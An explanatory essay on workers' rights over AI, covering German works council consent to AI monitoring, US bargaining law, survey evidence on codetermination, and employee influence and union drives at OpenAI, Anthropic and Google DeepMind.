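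In 1964 the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer, Fibreboard, had to bargain before replacing its maintenance staff with a contractor's. In 1981, in First National Maintenance, it held that a company need not bargain over closing part of its business for purely economic reasons, although it must bargain over the effects on staff. A unionised American call-centre company would have to negotiate over how AI scores affect pay and discipline. If it replaced its agents with AI, the union would cite Fibreboard, because the company would still be providing the same service. The company would reply that it was changing the nature of its business. Even if it lost that argument, it would have to negotiate over the decision but would not have to reach an agreement. Once talks reach a genuine deadlock, an employer may generally impose its last offer, and the union's main remaining option is to strike.

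### German works councils and AI

A German employer needs the works council's consent to introduce a monitoring system, and if they reach a deadlock, the conciliation committee decides. The courts apply this rule to any system that can record employees' behaviour or performance, whatever the employer intends to do with it. For the call centre, the committee might allow scores for teams but not for individuals, or require the company to delete recordings after thirty days.

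The law firm Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) lists more than a dozen relevant rights. Employers need the council's consent for general principles for assessing staff and for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, including guidelines that rely on AI. If an employer goes ahead without required consent, the council can ask a labour court to suspend the system, and employees may not have to follow instructions based on it.

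Councils often lack the knowledge to judge an AI system. They used to have to show that they needed an expert before hiring one at the employer's expense. Since the Works Council Modernization Act of 2021, they no longer have to show this when they must assess the introduction or use of AI. The council and the employer must still agree on the expert and the fee.

The Hamburg labour court found a limit to these rights in January 2024, when it refused a group works council an injunction against an employer's guidelines on ChatGPT and similar tools. The guidelines let staff use the tools at work through a web browser, with accounts they opened themselves, and the council objected that the employer had not asked for its consent. The court held that the guidelines concerned how employees do their work, which the employer may decide alone, and not their general conduct at the workplace, which requires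 consent. The council's right over monitoring did not apply either, because the employer had no access to what the chatbot's provider recorded. This was a lower court's decision in urgent proceedings, and it depended heavily on staff using private accounts.

For the call-centre company, the rules work out roughly as follows.

| The company's plan | The council's right | If they cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
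| AI scores each agent's calls | Consent | The conciliation committee decides |
| Staff get company chatbot accounts, and managers can see the usage logs | Consent | The conciliation committee decides |
| Staff may use a chatbot through private accounts | Information, but no consent on the Hamburg court's reasoning | The company decides |
| AI helps choose which agents to dismiss | Consent to the selection guidelines | The conciliation committee decides |
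| AI replaces all the agents | Negotiation | The company may proceed, but the committee can impose compensation |

The council's power is weakest in the last row, where the agents have most to lose.

European Union law adds much less. Article 26(7) of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before they use a high-risk AI system at the workplace. It does not require employers to consult anyone or obtain consent. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or evaluate employees' performance, so the call-scoring system would count, but an ordinary writing assistant would not. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for employment systems.

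### Do these rights change anything?

The most detailed evidence comes from *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* (Krzywdzinski and Wotschack, 2026), which reports a telephone survey by the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research institute. The survey covered managers at 385 companies in 2024 and 440 in 2025, along with works council members, mostly chairs, at 224 of those companies in 2024 and 233 in 2025. Every company had a works council and at least 50 employees, and the sample favoured larger companies and industries likely to use AI. The survey therefore covers workplaces where the law should work relatively well.

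Even there, only 53% of the councils said in 2025 that they were regularly involved in introducing new technologies, and only 35% in planning them, when companies make many of the important design choices. The share that said management gave them enough information to understand the AI in use rose from 25% to 37% in a year. Only 17% had used the right to an expert introduced in 2021. One reason may be that 28% were in dispute with management over what counts as AI.

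Written agreements on AI are spreading from a low base. In the survey, 4 companies had an agreement specifically on AI in 2024, and 31 had one in 2025. Among the 160 companies that took part in both years, the number rose from 2 to 12, so changes in the sample do not explain all of the increase. The survey does not show how strict these agreements are or whether managers follow them.

*Zwei Welten der KI in der Arbeitswelt* (Krzywdzinski, 2024) found that employees accepted AI more readily where works councils were involved. This is only a correlation. Managers who get on well with their staff may both involve the council and meet less resistance, and a harmless tool is easier to agree on than an intrusive one. In the second survey, the share of council members who saw high acceptance of AI among employees had risen from 28% to 40% in a year, although council involvement had not changed significantly.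 Something else must have driven most of that rise, and Krzywdzinski and Wotschack point to employees' growing experience with chatbots.

The institute's paper does not contain the stronger claim, made in heise online's *AI Turbo in Operation*, that employees report stressful work intensification much less often where management involves the council from the start. The survey's respondents were managers and council members, not ordinary employees.

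Other surveys have similar limits. The WSI, an institute linked to the German trade unions, questioned councils in about 3,700 workplaces in both 2023 and 2025. Böckler Impuls (2026) reported that just over half of those whose workplaces had introduced AI noticed no change in the intensity of work. Many others saw their workload fall, and the number of jobs rose slightly over two years, according to *Mehr Arbeit, weniger Jobs* (2026). These findings are reassuring about AI's early effects, but all these workplaces had councils, so we cannot tell from the figures what the councils contributed. Writing for the OECD, Cazes does compare European companies with and without worker representation, and reports better working conditions after AI adoption in those with it. However, her data come from a single point in time, and companies with representation may have treated their staff better even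 before adopting AI.

Case studies show more about how representatives use their rights. Doellgast, Wagner and O'Brady compared contact centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway, where managers used software to monitor agents remotely and plan their work. Worker representatives in both countries acted to protect agents' privacy and discretion, but drew on different sources of power, including codetermination rights, the enforcement of data protection law and established cooperation between unions and management. This suggests that a formal veto is one of several ways to limit monitoring. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) similarly compares works council initiatives in three German information and communications technology companies to investigate which conditions give workers influence over AI tools. Because these studies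 cover only two or three companies each, they cannot show how common such influence is.

Workers also seem to influence the terms on which companies use AI more than the companies' reasons for using it. In *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management*, Kalff and Simbeck (2026) combined interviews and group discussions with a survey of 410 people on AI in German personnel departments. They found that codetermination is one of the factors that shape how companies introduce AI, but that AI mainly serves efficiency and rationalization. In the Weizenbaum survey, 40% of managers whose companies had gained productivity from AI said they had used the gains to reduce staff, and 70% said they had used them to cut overtime.

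### The complaint of delay

Employers object most to how long codetermination takes. Covington warns that conciliation proceedings often delay AI projects substantially. The CHRO Association, an American group for heads of human resources, cautions its members in *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) that German employee representatives hold "a veto, not just a voice".

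A company that needs consent cannot start without it, so some delay is certain, but how much is harder to establish. Martin Krzywdzinski of the Weizenbaum Institute told heise online that consultation may occasionally slow a project, though he considered the time well spent. Schneider, Stettes and Vogel analysed a survey of companies by the German Economic Institute, which employers fund. They found that in 2018 more than 90% of managements either agreed with their works council from the outset or eventually negotiated a joint solution, and that there was no significant link between how digitalized a company was and whether it had a council. But these figures predate generative AI, and a high rate of agreement doesn't rule out long waits.

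All the companies in the Weizenbaum survey had works councils, and 74% of them were using or testing AI in 2025. Councils do not prevent companies from adopting AI, but the survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these companies would have adopted it faster without councils.

Employers can avoid some of the delay by negotiating less often. CHRO Association's *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026) recommends one master agreement with an addendum for each system, and a permanent joint committee, instead of separate talks about every tool. This is sensible when software changes every few months, but workers risk having their council consent to a broad category of AI before anyone knows what the next product in it can record.

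Germany's governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI. According to Covington, the coalition expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals, which may include changes to works councils' statutory rights.

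## Can employees help govern the companies that build AI?

Employees of the frontier AI labs build the most capable general models, whereas screenwriters and German works councils usually negotiate over AI that another company built. Some lab employees want a say in which models their employer releases, how safe those models must be and who may use them. The Webbs would have left these decisions to directors and consumers, and the labs' rules also exclude employees from them.

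### Who appoints the directors

A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes every director of OpenAI's commercial company (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. Otherwise, the chief executive, Sam Altman, or a designated alternative decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

At Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints four of the seven directors. The trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Shareholders elect the other three directors, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes.

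Neither arrangement gives employees, as employees, a seat or a vote. An Anthropic researcher who owns voting shares can vote them, but the founders can outvote all other shareholders combined.

### Why executives listen anyway

Employees' informal power comes from how hard they are to replace. In Brookings' early 2025 commentary *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist who invests in AI recalls a technologist telling him that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The commentary puts the pay of standout researchers at $5 million or more a year. Competition between the labs then pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026).

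A researcher with several offers risks little by threatening to leave, and if her colleagues would follow her, the company could lose months of work to a rival. Executives therefore have a reason to give way as long as doing so would hurt them less than the departures would. On this reasoning, staff should do well when many of them agree and the demand is easy to meet. They should do badly when meeting it would lose the company a government's goodwill, and events since 2023 mostly fit both predictions.

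On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees wanted him back and threatened to leave en masse. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Investors also pressed for his return, so the employees did not achieve it alone, but this was still their greatest show of strength. It is an awkward precedent for anyone who hopes that employees will restrain executives, because they used their power to bring one back after the board that was supposed to supervise him had dismissed him.

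Employee pressure failed in the military disputes of 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. In February, nearly 900 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their own leaders to refuse the same uses. But OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing, seemingly on terms Anthropic had rejected, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware and robotics work, resigned over the deal. The government cancelled Anthropic's contracts and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, so the other labs could see what might happen if they refused too. In late April, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose",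 although more than 600 of its employees had asked it not to.

In July, about a thousand employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition addressed to the government instead of their employers (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026). OpenAI later backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill on independent audits in California. Employees told Curi they had helped move the company towards regulation. OpenAI said its policy followed from what it saw in its own technology, and Curi's sources pointed out that executives were also reacting to safety incidents and a political backlash. The petition may have helped, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the incidents and the backlash.

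Staff influence is easier to trace in the case of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In 2025, he and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on American elections) that backs pro-AI candidates. The group expected another $25 million in early 2026. OpenAI employees criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. According to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), Brockman messaged staff in June that he felt terrible about the distraction and had no plans to give more. The public learned of this only on 30 September.

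Some employees pledged more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC, but only in July, too late to have changed Brockman's mind. His own message is better evidence that their criticism did. Lovely, who reported on the internal messages for Semafor, credited the staff in his headline, *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (2026). But OpenAI gave up nothing when Brockman backed down, and Leading the Future had $50 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

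### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026, the day after the Brockman story broke, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three employees. The company alleged that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken the "deep level of trust" needed to keep its systems safe.

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who had all worked on safety and alignment, gave their own account the following week in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking a story to the press about model designs that would be harder to monitor. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, an outside evaluator of AI models, during the investigation of an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He said he had tried to follow the company's policies while it was still writing them. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments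 to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, and said that board members and senior executives knew about this work. Wang had been given access to an executive's email for recruiting. She said she had asked the IT department to remove her access, but it had failed to act. She also said that when she accidentally opened a sensitive message, she told the executive within minutes.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right, and any company may dismiss people who disclose its secrets. But a German employer with a works council would have had to hear its views before dismissing the three. At OpenAI, they made their case to the oversight bodies after losing their jobs. They asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and to keep Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access.

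Their dismissal also suggests that having scarce skills protects some researchers better than others. A lab falls behind if it loses the people who train its models, but losing those who look for faults in the models may even speed up its next release.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

Staff at Google DeepMind in London are seeking union recognition, which means an employer accepts that a union bargains for a defined group of staff. Google employees had previously relied on informal pressure such as petitions. In 2018 thousands of them protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google declined to renew its contract. It then published a commitment not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 it removed the commitment, and the union drive began.

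In a vote that the Communication Workers Union (CWU) dates to May 2026, 98% of its participating members at Google DeepMind supported seeking recognition. Nolan noted in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026) that only CWU members took part, so the result does not show how the rest of the office felt. The CWU and another union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 staff.

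The organisers made four main demands:

- an end to the use of Google's AI by the US and Israeli militaries
- the return of the old commitment on weapons and surveillance
- an independent body to oversee ethics
- a right for each employee to refuse work on a project for moral reasons

One worker told The National (2026) that staff would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop improving Gemini.

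Google refused on 19 May but offered talks through ACAS, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. It described the request as one to bargain over "pay, hours and holiday", Muvija M reported for Reuters in *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks produced no agreement. John Chadfield of the CWU said management had treated them as box-ticking, while Google said it had acted in good faith. On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can impose recognition, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of WIRED's reporting, *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026).

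Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, won a concession by other means. She resigned in October over the company's military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026) and made public an employment contract that barred researchers from disparaging the company for life. DeepMind is now looking to amend its employment contracts, Steinhorn wrote in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* on 1 December 2026. By then the organisers expected to ballot about 1,200 employees soon, but no date was public.

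### What the union could win

Rules in force since 6 April 2026 have made the ballot easier to win. A union no longer has to show in advance that most of the workers are likely to support it, according to the government notice *New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*. The law firm Osborne Clarke notes that the union still needs 10% of them as members, which would be 120 people in a group of 1,200. To win, a union used to need both a majority of the votes and the support of 40% of the whole group, here 480 people. Now a majority of the votes is enough, so if 500 people vote, 251 can win recognition for everyone.

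The recognition process can be slow. The CWU applied in May 2025 for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge, and the Central Arbitration Committee declared in June 2026 that the union was not entitled to it (*Recognition Decision*, 2026).

A greater obstacle is the limit on what the union may bargain about once it has won. When the committee imposes recognition, the *Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992* defines collective bargaining as negotiation over pay, hours and holidays, unless the two sides agree to add other matters. DeepMind's staff could therefore win the ballot and still have no right to negotiate over whether an army uses Gemini without Google's agreement, which they lack now. The unions' own *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks for bargaining over only these three subjects.

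Judges have some room to interpret those subjects. The airline Jet2, forced to recognise its pilots' union, argued that it had to negotiate over only a few aspects of rosters. The Court of Appeal sided with the pilots, according to Employment Cases Update's *British Airline Pilots Association v Jet2.Com Ltd* (2017). But unlike a roster, a contract with the Pentagon does not determine when researchers work.

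Recognition could still help indirectly, by bringing in members and making a strike more credible. But British law protects strikes only over listed workplace matters, and a strike mainly about Google's choice of customers might not qualify. The demand most likely to succeed is probably the right to refuse a project, since it resembles an ordinary term of employment and Google could grant it without giving up any contracts.

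### An elected director or a works council

A union may not be able to influence the decisions that matter most to these employees, so some writers propose changing the companies' structure. The Brookings commentary suggests that staff press for an elected representative on the board or a works council to advise executives. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* proposes worker-run committees with a say in decisions now left to management, and recommends that the committees include support and quality-assurance staff as well as elite engineers. It also cites Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotech firm that in 2021 gave employees shares with ten times the votes of common stock.

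Either lab could have an elected director without changing its governance structure. The OpenAI Foundation could hold a staff election and appoint the winner, and Anthropic's trust could presumably do the same with one of its four seats. A works council is harder to set up in the United States, where an employer may not create or dominate a body that deals with it over pay or working conditions, so a council set up by a lab would have to keep to subjects such as model safety.

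The best argument for letting employees help govern AI companies is that they learn of dangers early. Korbak and his co-authors say that safety staff see risks before anyone else, and a director elected by those staff could take a warning to the board without going through the chief executive. Staff can also act faster than a legislature.

It is less clear whether employees would act in the public interest. The Brookings author expects them to care less about the share price than their leaders do, but many employees own shares, and those at Anthropic can now check the price every day. The Collective Intelligence Project concedes that employees cannot necessarily be relied on when a small elite stands to gain so much. Still, hundreds of employees signed a petition for regulation that might reduce the value of their shares.

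Even selfless employees would not represent everyone affected by AI, the boundary problem that Dahl's critics raised. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to human survival than about military contracts, so the agenda might depend on which office voted. The Collective Intelligence Project would therefore add a council of experts and members of the public, possibly with a board seat.

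Governments have a further objection, which is that it seems undemocratic for a few hundred well-paid engineers to stop an elected government from getting AI for its army. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. In practice, engineers have only been able to stop their own company from supplying the army. Amazon and Microsoft took over the Maven work after Google withdrew, and OpenAI signed when Anthropic would not. Staff at one lab therefore have no real veto over a government, and their victories there may change little.

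These objections are strongest against giving staff a veto. A single director elected by staff would have information and a vote but could not block anything alone, and the German evidence suggests that minority seats do companies little harm. But the other directors could outvote the staff director, and confidentiality might stop that director from warning the public. The proposal would work better alongside clear protection for employees who report dangers.

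### Automating the researchers

DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that they want a union now, before companies can claim that AI has made researchers replaceable too. Nolan cites current and former Google employees who say that cost-cutting, AI spending and layoffs across the technology sector have already weakened their bargaining power since the Maven protest.

DeepMind's researchers are still hard to replace. Steinhorn reports that the company has had no layoffs in years and worries about losing staff. Steinhorn also reports that the technology changes so fast that training replacements may be nearly impossible. Liguori argues that the labs could not withstand a strike because their systems need continuous maintenance. Her argument holds only while people do that maintenance. If AI agents could keep the existing models running, a strike would delay new models, but customers might not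 notice it for months.

Automation may even strengthen the remaining employees' position for a while, because each of them directs more of the work. They would lose that advantage if AI could also decide what to try next.

Employees' power to threaten resignation will weaken once a lab can do without those employees. A board seat would not depend as much on their being hard to replace, which is a reason to ask for one while executives still fear resignations. If the staff then shrank to a few dozen, their director would keep the same vote, but it would be harder to justify giving so few people their own seat.
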